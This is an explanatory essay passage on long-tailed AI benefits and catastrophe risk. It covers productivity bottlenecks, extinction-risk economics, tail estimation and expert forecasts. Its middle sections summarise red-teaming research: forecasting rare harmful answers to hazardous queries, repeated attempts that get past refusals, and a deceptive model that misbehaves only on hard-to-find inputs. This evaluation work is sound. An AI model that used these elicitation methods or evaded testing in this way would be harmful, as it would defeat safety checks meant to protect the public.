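The main argument against a long upper tail is that most useful things need several inputs at once. Suppose output equals the smallest of n independent inputs, each following a Pareto distribution with index α and minimum 1. Output exceeds x only if every input does, so

S(x) = x^(−α) × … × x^(−α) = x^(−nα).

When the smallest input sets total output, a huge value of any other input adds nothing. Three inputs that each have a tail index of 1 have infinite means, but their minimum has a tail index of 3 and a mean of 1.5. If one input is human attention, which has a maximum, output has a maximum too. In the earlier account of harm, by contrast, the factors multiply, so one huge value can make the product huge.

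The best recent evidence on bottlenecks comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026 with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, and followed both groups for 30 weeks.

Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of lines changed by 228%, commits (saved batches of changes) by 36%, and published releases by 10%. Agents that write code under the developer's supervision raised lines changed by 741%, commits by 109%, and releases by 20%. Together with agents that work alone, these tools raised commits by about 180% and projects by 50%. The combined rise in releases was 30%, which excludes agents that work alone because they cannot publish releases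 themselves.

People may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate these effects. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Busy periods could explain part of the rise in commits from AI tools, but not most of it. The estimates for releases are less certain because they are about as small as Docker's effect on commits.

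The study also fits a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If one stage's output rises by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

This never exceeds 1.59, however large A becomes. Carrying the measured gain from code completion through the five steps from lines of code to releases gives 9.1% more releases. Infinitely fast code-writing would give only 9.5% more, so on these numbers code completion already provides almost all of the benefit of faster code-writing.

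That limit applies to tools that help only with writing code. Agents raised releases by more than the fitted model predicts, probably because they also help with later stages, and their effect on commits grew when better AI models came out. The fitted model also holds human effort fixed at each stage, but developers who write less code themselves can spend more time on review. The limit on the benefit therefore rises as AI takes over more stages, and it disappears if people are no longer needed at any of them.

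Sales and downloads should show a long upper tail more directly, since one hit can outweigh thousands of failures. Before coding agents spread, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month, and by April 2026 the number had risen to about 100,000. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. If app use had followed an unchanged Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, doubling the number of apps would have doubled total use on average and made the biggest hit about 59% bigger.

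Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse than the earlier ones or users have no more attention to give. They conclude that the new apps include no wave of blockbusters. That is right for the period they cover, but three months is a short time for an app to gain users. Seeing no rare successes over a year or so is also weak evidence about how large such successes can be.

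Mathematics and science may have longer upper tails than software. An app competes for people's time, but a proof or a protein structure can be valuable even if only a few specialists look at it, because others can build on it indefinitely. If a handful of discoveries were worth more than all the rest, a measure of average output, such as a 30% rise in releases, would miss most of the benefit. Bottlenecks still matter, but they differ between fields. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, while a promising drug has to go through years of trials in patients. Large gains should therefore appear soonest where checking is quick, although a theorem may be worth little outside mathematics until somebody finds a use for it.

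### How much extinction risk faster growth would justify

If the benefits of AI are long-tailed in money, whether they could make up for a risk of extinction depends on how much extra money improves people's lives. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) models a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. The risk figures are illustrative, and Jones calls them "completely made up".

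Let u(c) be the value of a year of life with consumption c, where death has a value of zero. After T years the chance of survival is e^(−δT) and consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), so society chooses T to make e^(−δT) × u(c) as large as possible. It should continue until

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so the left-hand side is now about 6. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

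If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, then under logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption is worth the same amount, society should stop using it after 40 years. By then consumption has risen 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. Economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster than this as people get richer. The parameter γ measures how fast it falls, and is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, even under logarithmic utility.

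This is because utility has an upper bound when γ is above 1. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, Jones's utility function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life is worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7, so no amount of wealth can add more than a sixth of what extinction would take away. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, but it still has a thin tail when consumption has a Pareto tail.

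A long upper tail in consumption does not by itself offset a risk of extinction. Suppose AI offered a single permanent move to a new level of consumption, drawn from a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 and today's level as its minimum. Expected consumption would be infinite, but taking the offer over staying at today's level would justify at most a 14% risk of extinction under logarithmic utility, and about 8% with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 2.

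In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI, which carries a one-time risk of extinction, or continues with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. In the columns headed "infinite", AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite | Infinite, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
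| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, the value of wealth has a ceiling, so infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify far more risk, because the value of extra years has no such ceiling. Jones supposes that AI might cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, so the total discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. This change alone makes the future a third more valuable and justifies a 25% risk.

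The result is very sensitive to the discount rate. If Jones sets the rate before mortality at −0.45% instead of 1%, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91% when AI halves mortality but falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when it does not. Caring more about the future can therefore justify taking more risk or less. The 91% comes almost entirely from total discount rates of 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, so a small change in either would change it a lot. The calculation also counts the welfare of the additional people who are alive because mortality is lower, so someone who gives them no weight would accept less risk.

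The more cautious utility functions give no positive value to the lives of many poor people. The value of a year of life falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700, with γ at 2, and at about $11,000 with γ at 3. Billions of people live on less and plainly value their lives. Logarithmic utility gives a year of life positive value until consumption falls to about $100 a year, but it also implies accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. A function that is logarithmic at low incomes and flattens at high ones would fit the intuitions that poor people's lives have value and that a one-in-three risk is too high. The acceptable risk would then depend on whose income society uses. Even with γ at 2, someone with half the average American consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk, while the average American would stop after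 4.5 years.

Jones points out that the two tails are connected, since an AI capable enough to transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten human survival. Society may be able to wait and lower the risk first by spending on safety, and Jones's cutoffs apply only once further delay would not help. His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

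## Estimating a tail from limited data

Most tail indices for wars, epidemics and data breaches are estimated from a few dozen to a few hundred large events. AI has caused far fewer serious accidents, so we can infer little about how large the next one could be. Developers can learn more about a single AI model because they can run it thousands of times, and they can sometimes use the results to forecast failures that nobody has yet seen.

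### Why averages settle slowly

When a distribution has a finite variance, the typical error of an average of n observations shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many observations. When the tail index α lies between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks only as n^(−(1−1/α)). Halving it takes eight times as many observations if α is 1.5, and 2,048 times as many if α is 1.1.

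In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) asks how many observations from a long-tailed distribution give an average with the same expected absolute error as 30 observations from a normal distribution. His answer is 543 for a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3, and 120 for a Student t distribution, a symmetric bell-shaped curve, with the same index. He puts the number at more than a billion for a Pareto with an index of about 1.14, where the top 20% of events account for about 80% of the total.

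These numbers are too high, because Taleb calculates them with a shortcut that does not follow from his own definition. A Pareto with an index of 3 has a finite variance, which guarantees that 114 observations are enough. Applying the definition to the convergence rates in his table gives about 60 observations for the Pareto and 45 for the Student t. With an index of 1.14, the definition requires about 1.6 million observations. His practical point still holds, because nobody will ever have data on 1.6 million catastrophes.

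### The Hill estimator

Statisticians therefore often estimate the tail index directly from the largest events. The best-known method is one that Bruce Hill proposed in 1975. Choose a threshold u, take the k losses above it, and add up the logarithms of their ratios to the threshold. The estimate is

α̂ = k / [ln(X₁/u) + … + ln(X_k/u)].

It works because the logarithm of a Pareto-distributed loss, measured from the minimum, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

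Suppose four accidents have caused losses of 100, 40, 20 and 15, and the threshold is 10. Dividing each loss by the threshold and taking natural logarithms gives 2.30, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.41, which add up to 4.79. The estimated tail exponent is 4/4.79, or about 0.84, which implies an infinite mean. Without the largest loss, the estimate is 3/2.48, or about 1.21, which implies a finite mean. If these were the only losses above 10 among 100 accidents, the estimated chance that the next accident's loss exceeds 1,000 would be about 1 in 1,200 with the largest loss and 1 in 8,600 without it.

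The choice of threshold can affect the estimate as much as the largest loss does. Raising the threshold from 10 to 14 leaves the same four losses above it but moves the estimate from 0.84 to 1.16. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that may not follow a power law, while a high one leaves too few losses to work with.

The standard error of the estimate is about α/√k, so with four losses it is half the estimate itself. A 95% interval for this example runs from 0.23, an extremely long tail, to 1.83, well above the 1 needed for a finite mean. If the estimate were 1.2, it would take about 144 losses above the threshold to put it two standard errors above 1.

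The formula also produces a tail index when losses don't follow a power law. For exponential losses with a mean of 1, the index is about 1.7 at a threshold of 1, 5.9 at 5 and 10.9 at 10. Under a true power law, the estimate stays level as the threshold rises, so a steady increase is a sign of a thinner tail. But only one in 150 of these exponential losses exceeds 5, so someone with a short record would see only the misleading estimate of 1.7.

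### Peaks over a threshold

Peaks-over-threshold fitting does not assume a power law from the start. For a wide class of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−(x−u)/β). If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u + β/|ξ|. Multiplying the result by the share of all losses that exceed u gives the overall chance of a loss above x. Perrier suggests this distribution for the harm that follows when an AI system crosses a critical threshold, but does not fit it to any data.

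Allowing for every kind of tail makes the margin of error larger. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of extreme events used in the estimate. For the 25 large epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, where ξ was 1.62, this gives 0.52, which matches the published margin. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take nearly 700 such epidemics.

Neither method can show that a dragon king is possible when the sample contains only ordinary accidents. A larger sample of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong.

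### What a clean record proves

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of a major war or pandemic, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1%, the probability of thirty years without one is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the probability is 97%. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should, after thirty years without a catastrophe, give the lower one a probability of only 57%. Yet the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next thirty years is 26% at the higher risk and 3% at the lower.

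A clean record is much better at ruling out high risks than low ones. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of thirty clean years would be only about 4%. By the "rule of three", if an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. Thirty clean years therefore put the yearly risk below about 10%, and it would take about 3,000 to put it below 0.1%.

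Observing more systems at once does not always reduce the time needed to gather evidence about rare faults. If a thousand hospitals use the same model for three years, they provide 3,000 hospital-years of evidence about faults that affect one hospital at a time, but only three years of evidence about a fault that would affect them all together.

Extinction adds another difficulty, because nobody survives to observe it. Imagine 1,000 worlds with a yearly extinction risk of 1% and another 1,000 with a risk of 0.1%. After thirty years, about 740 of the riskier worlds and 970 of the safer ones still have inhabitants, none of whom has seen their world go extinct. Philosophers disagree about whether this record is evidence that a world is safe. Some argue that it is not, since the inhabitants could not have observed anything else. Others argue that the inhabitants should lean towards thinking their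 world is one of the safer ones, because about 57% of the surviving worlds are. At these levels of risk the disagreement makes little practical difference, because 57% is close to an even chance. The problem nearly disappears for catastrophes that leave most people alive to record them.

All these calculations assume a constant risk, but AI systems change while people gather the data. Suppose the yearly risk has doubled every year for a decade and has just reached 1%. The decade had a 98% chance of passing without a catastrophe. If the doubling continues, the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years is 51%.

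### Forecasting the rare behaviour of one model

A developer that tests one finished model has an easier problem. The model stays the same, the developer can run it as often as the budget allows, and a larger test can later check the forecast. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the generalised Pareto distribution, to predict failures among tens of thousands of queries from tests on 100 to 1,000. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested. Their method has five steps:

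1. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A single answer either shows it or does not, but p indicates how close a query comes to causing a failure even if every answer so far has been harmless.
2. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
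3. They assume that for high scores the logarithm of the survival function is a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative. Extreme value theory offers a reason. The maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three distributions for a wide range of starting points, and one of the three, the Gumbel, implies this line.
4. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.
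5. They extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, which is −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability. This is their forecast for the worst of n queries.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight-line forecast assumes it falls by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

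This method is closely related to the Hill estimator, which amounts to fitting a straight line to the same logarithm, with the logarithm of the loss in place of the score. With only ten points, the slope from either method is uncertain by about a third.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all seeking hazardous chemical or biological information, and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the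 time, compared with 72% for the baseline, and became more accurate as the test set grew.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular answer, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the team sampled many answers to each query and looked for useful information in them. In some cases, no test query succeeded more than half the time but a query in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

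The team also used the forecasts to decide which of two models, with different costs, should write the test queries. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Accuracy was higher when the decision mattered more, and was 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

Many queries that are each unlikely to produce the behaviour can together be as dangerous as one query that is likely to produce it. The chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour is 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance for query i. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance, the combined chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

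### Where the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, did the same but used real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. The behaviour they forecast was beginning a response with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

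They trace the errors to chance and to two conditions that may not hold. The first is that the line stays straight beyond the test data. If the scores themselves follow a lognormal or Pareto distribution, for example, the line bends and the forecast is too low. The second is that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. This is a small-scale version of the dragon-king problem, because a line fitted to ordinary prompts can't predict these failures.

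Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They train it until its worst failures fall on the line predicted from its ordinary behaviour. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast about sixtyfold and also made the worst leaks far less likely. However, the training needed a safeguard, because in a run without one the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

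### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

The forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when a failure appears only once in thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully on a single attempt, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. An automated judge classified the answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the questions at least once even if every answer were harmless. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, but counts of very rare failures are sensitive to rare scoring mistakes.

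Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They draw answers from a version of the model that they have altered to misbehave more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that an innocent rewording of a question can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

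Differences between questions also explain why repeated attempts overcome defences slowly. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for individual questions, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. But the average across questions followed a power law, because many questions had success rates close to zero. For example, if every value of p from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the average of (1 − p)^k would be 1/(k + 1). Attempts on the easy questions succeed early, which leaves the harder ones. A mixture of thin-tailed accidents can have a long tail in the same way. So a tester who sees new successes become rare can't conclude that they are about to stop.

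Some failures depend on a rare input instead of an unlucky answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random input makes a model produce a particular token, which is a word or part of a word. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers so that they could find these probabilities by brute force, with about 4.3 billion samples. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be much use.

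Methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger the output did best, followed by a method that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extended its tail. But searching can't always work. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular code. That code's probability is still easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton are interested in such cases because a deceptive model might behave well in every test and misbehave only on inputs that a tester would struggle to find.

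Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined both approaches on the same small models. For the rarest outputs, the search methods often estimated a probability of zero, while the method based on internal activity gave estimates that were too high. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a new method that is less biased, but its errors vary more from one output to another. They conclude that the best choice depends on the purpose. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer a method that errs on the high side.

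In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often commercial models show rare behaviour, without access to the models' internal workings. They break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces an answer above a certain length, one in ten of those answers passes a second threshold, and one in ten of those passes a third, then the probability of an answer passing the third threshold is 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce runaway answers that waste computing power.

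Their prompts come from a mathematical rule for combining tokens, and the estimates changed substantially when they changed the rule. They therefore offer the results as a common standard for comparing models, not as the rate real users would see. OpenAI has simulated realistic use instead, but according to Eshra and colleagues, that approach loses precision once a behaviour is rare enough.

### From a fixed model to the world

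Forecasts of a model's rare behaviour depend on conditions that a developer can at least partly set up, but these conditions hardly ever hold for AI's effects on the world.

| Condition | One fixed model under test | AI in the world |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays the same | Yes, until the next update | No, because models, users and defences keep changing |
| Many trials are possible | Thousands or millions | There is one history |
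| Each trial shows how close it came to failure | Yes, through the elicitation probability | Only through scattered reports of near misses |
| The test resembles later use | Partly, if users do not adapt | Past accidents may have different causes from future ones |
| Trials are independent | Usually, if each query is separate | Often not, because systems share faults and influence one another |
| Someone can check the forecast safely | Yes, with a larger test | Not for catastrophes |

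Some of these conditions are becoming less realistic, even for a single model. The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that queries are independent. That is reasonable for separate conversations but not for agents that communicate, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. Testing each agent alone can miss what they do together.

Predicting how often a model will give dangerous answers is not enough to predict how much harm they will cause. If a developer learns that a model gives a dangerous answer about once in ten million queries, it can multiply that rate by the number of queries to predict how many such answers the model will give in a year. The damage depends on who receives them, what else those people need to cause harm, and how quickly anyone stops them. No test of the model measures those factors, and any of them could be long-tailed.

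## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe

AI's record is too short to show how likely extreme outcomes are, so researchers have asked people to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. In 2026, the median expert on one large panel gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Statisticians and psychologists have argued for years about whether such estimates are useful.

### The dispute over yes-or-no forecasts

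In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) criticised the single-number forecasts of COVID-19 that many research groups were making. When a quantity has a long tail, its average is a poor guide to what usually happens. In their lognormal example, 85% of outcomes are below the average, and half are less than 13% of the average. A forecaster who predicts the average harm will therefore usually seem far too gloomy, but predicting the typical outcome leaves out most of the harm. They regard any quantity with a tail index of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, because its sample average takes so many observations to stabilise.

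They accept that people can forecast whether a quantity will exceed a given size, but deny that this skill carries over to forecasting the size itself. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the example of a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall, because a fall could be much larger. The same point applies to harm. Events above a threshold K contribute

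K × S(K) + ∫ S(x) dx

to expected harm, where the integral runs from K to infinity. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, point out that people who multiply the threshold by its probability leave out the second term. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance of an accident that kills more than 1,000 people. The first term is 10 deaths. The second adds 20 if the tail is Pareto with an index of 1.5, and 100 if the index is 1.1.

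Large accidents can be more likely under one distribution than another and still contribute less expected harm. In the earlier comparison of an exponential and a Pareto with the same mean, the chance of an accident more than three times the average size is 5.0% under the exponential and 3.7% under the Pareto, but such accidents contribute 0.20 units of expected harm under the exponential and 0.33 under the Pareto.

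Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo also called "superforecasting" a masquerade. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock led the research that identified them. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the tournaments were never designed to measure tails. American intelligence agencies wanted better forecasts of near-term events, so the organisers chose events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting team's average Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 25% to 70% lower than its rivals'.

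Tetlock and colleagues argue that better probabilities and better preparation complement each other. In their illustration, ordinary forecasters who catch half of all real threats also raise false alarms in 31% of harmless cases, compared with 16% for superforecasters. A more cautious government can sound the alarm at a lower probability, and accurate forecasts reduce the false alarms this causes. They add that without any probabilities, anyone who can imagine a disaster could veto a new technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

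Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo partly concede this. They compare some warnings to frivolous lawsuits, and recommend precaution only for processes that multiply and threaten a whole system. But somebody still has to judge whether AI is such a process, which amounts to estimating a probability.

Both sides want governments to prepare more for systemic disasters, and neither thinks a good record on ordinary questions proves skill at forecasting rare events. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say nobody knows how quickly. They also agree that estimating a tail requires a whole distribution of outcomes.

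In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that the two approaches complement each other. They ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. It probably wouldn't, but Tetlock and colleagues give a better example, in which a president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic rises from 1% to 10%, and disagreements about AI are at least that large.

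The formula for expected harm also suggests a way to meet Taleb's objection. Its second term depends only on the probabilities of exceeding larger and larger sizes, so a forecaster who gives those probabilities at several sizes is forecasting severity. Taleb replies that matching an open-ended loss would take infinitely many yes-or-no bets, but deaths can't exceed the world's population. A 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity implies between 16 million and 160 million expected deaths from such events, a tenfold range. For a forecast about accidents that kill at least 50 people, the upper bound is 160 million times the lower. The objection is therefore very serious for low thresholds and much weaker for the highest.

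Taleb's preferred alternative, fitting a curve to past extremes, isn't available for AI because there are no past extremes to fit.

### What the panels forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on various risks. According to Rose Hadshar's summary of the results, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median AI expert, among about 30, gave 12%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither group had changed the other's mind much after four months of discussion.

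By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so the results do not show which group to trust on catastrophe.

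The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress do matter for their risk estimates, because the two were connected. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who had given a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 gave 1% for extinction when told to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. (The second question did not specify the cause.)

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also included superforecasters and members of the public. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster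 gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

The panel forecast the risk that more than 10% of humanity would die, using two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher in the rapid scenario. This fits the medians for 2050 and 2100, but the median for 2030 is more than twelve times higher. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without assuming either scenario.

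The highest probabilities of very large harm come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasons between rounds. The study's definition of catastrophic harm included deaths, financial losses, and civilisation-scale damage to less tangible things, such as democracy or privacy. The experts gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, is for the panel's average, and individual experts' answers varied more widely. Even with what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophe.

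Two questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus cover smaller catastrophes. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers an accident with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The second question raises the thresholds to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The figures in the table date from around the start of 2025.

| Harm | Panel | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
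|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | Longitudinal panel, experts, 2026 | | 62% | |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion, from a malfunction | Metaculus | 75% (before 2032) | | |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, from a malfunction | Metaculus | 25% (before 2032) | | |
| 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar intangible harm | Delphi study, 2025, highest of 24 risks | 21.5% | | |
| More than 10% of humanity | Longitudinal panel, experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | |
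| The same, slow AI progress | Longitudinal panel, experts, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, rapid AI progress | Longitudinal panel, experts, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| The same | Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same | Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
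| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the 2026 panel's median forecasts for 2050, the probability falls by a factor of about 30 as the death toll rises from 50 people to roughly 800 million. A power law through those two points would have a tail index of about 0.2, a longer tail than any of those measured for wars, epidemics or data breaches. But two points can't establish a power law, and the same forecasts would fit a belief that AI will cause either modest accidents or an almost total catastrophe, with little in between.

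Individual forecasts also vary widely around the medians. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses a December 2024 survey of researchers in which a quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

### Why the figures do not form one curve

The forecasts contradict one another if we treat them as points on a single survival function. The 2026 panel gave a one-in-four chance that an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would happen by 2031, given that it happened by 2050. For the panel's experts, this implies a probability of about 15% by 2031. Yet the Delphi experts gave a 21.5% probability to catastrophic harm from one kind of risk by late 2030, and most of what they counted as catastrophic would also meet the panel's lower threshold.

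Part of the explanation is that the thresholds equate deaths and money at very different rates. If preventing a death is worth about $10 million, a typical figure in American policy, then $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. By that measure, the Delphi study's money threshold is a hundred times lower than its threshold of a million deaths, while the panel's threshold of 50 deaths is 200 times lower than its threshold of $100 billion. Experts who predict a "catastrophe" in the Delphi study may therefore have a large financial loss in mind, and those who predict a "major harm event" on the panel may be thinking of an accident on the scale of a train crash.

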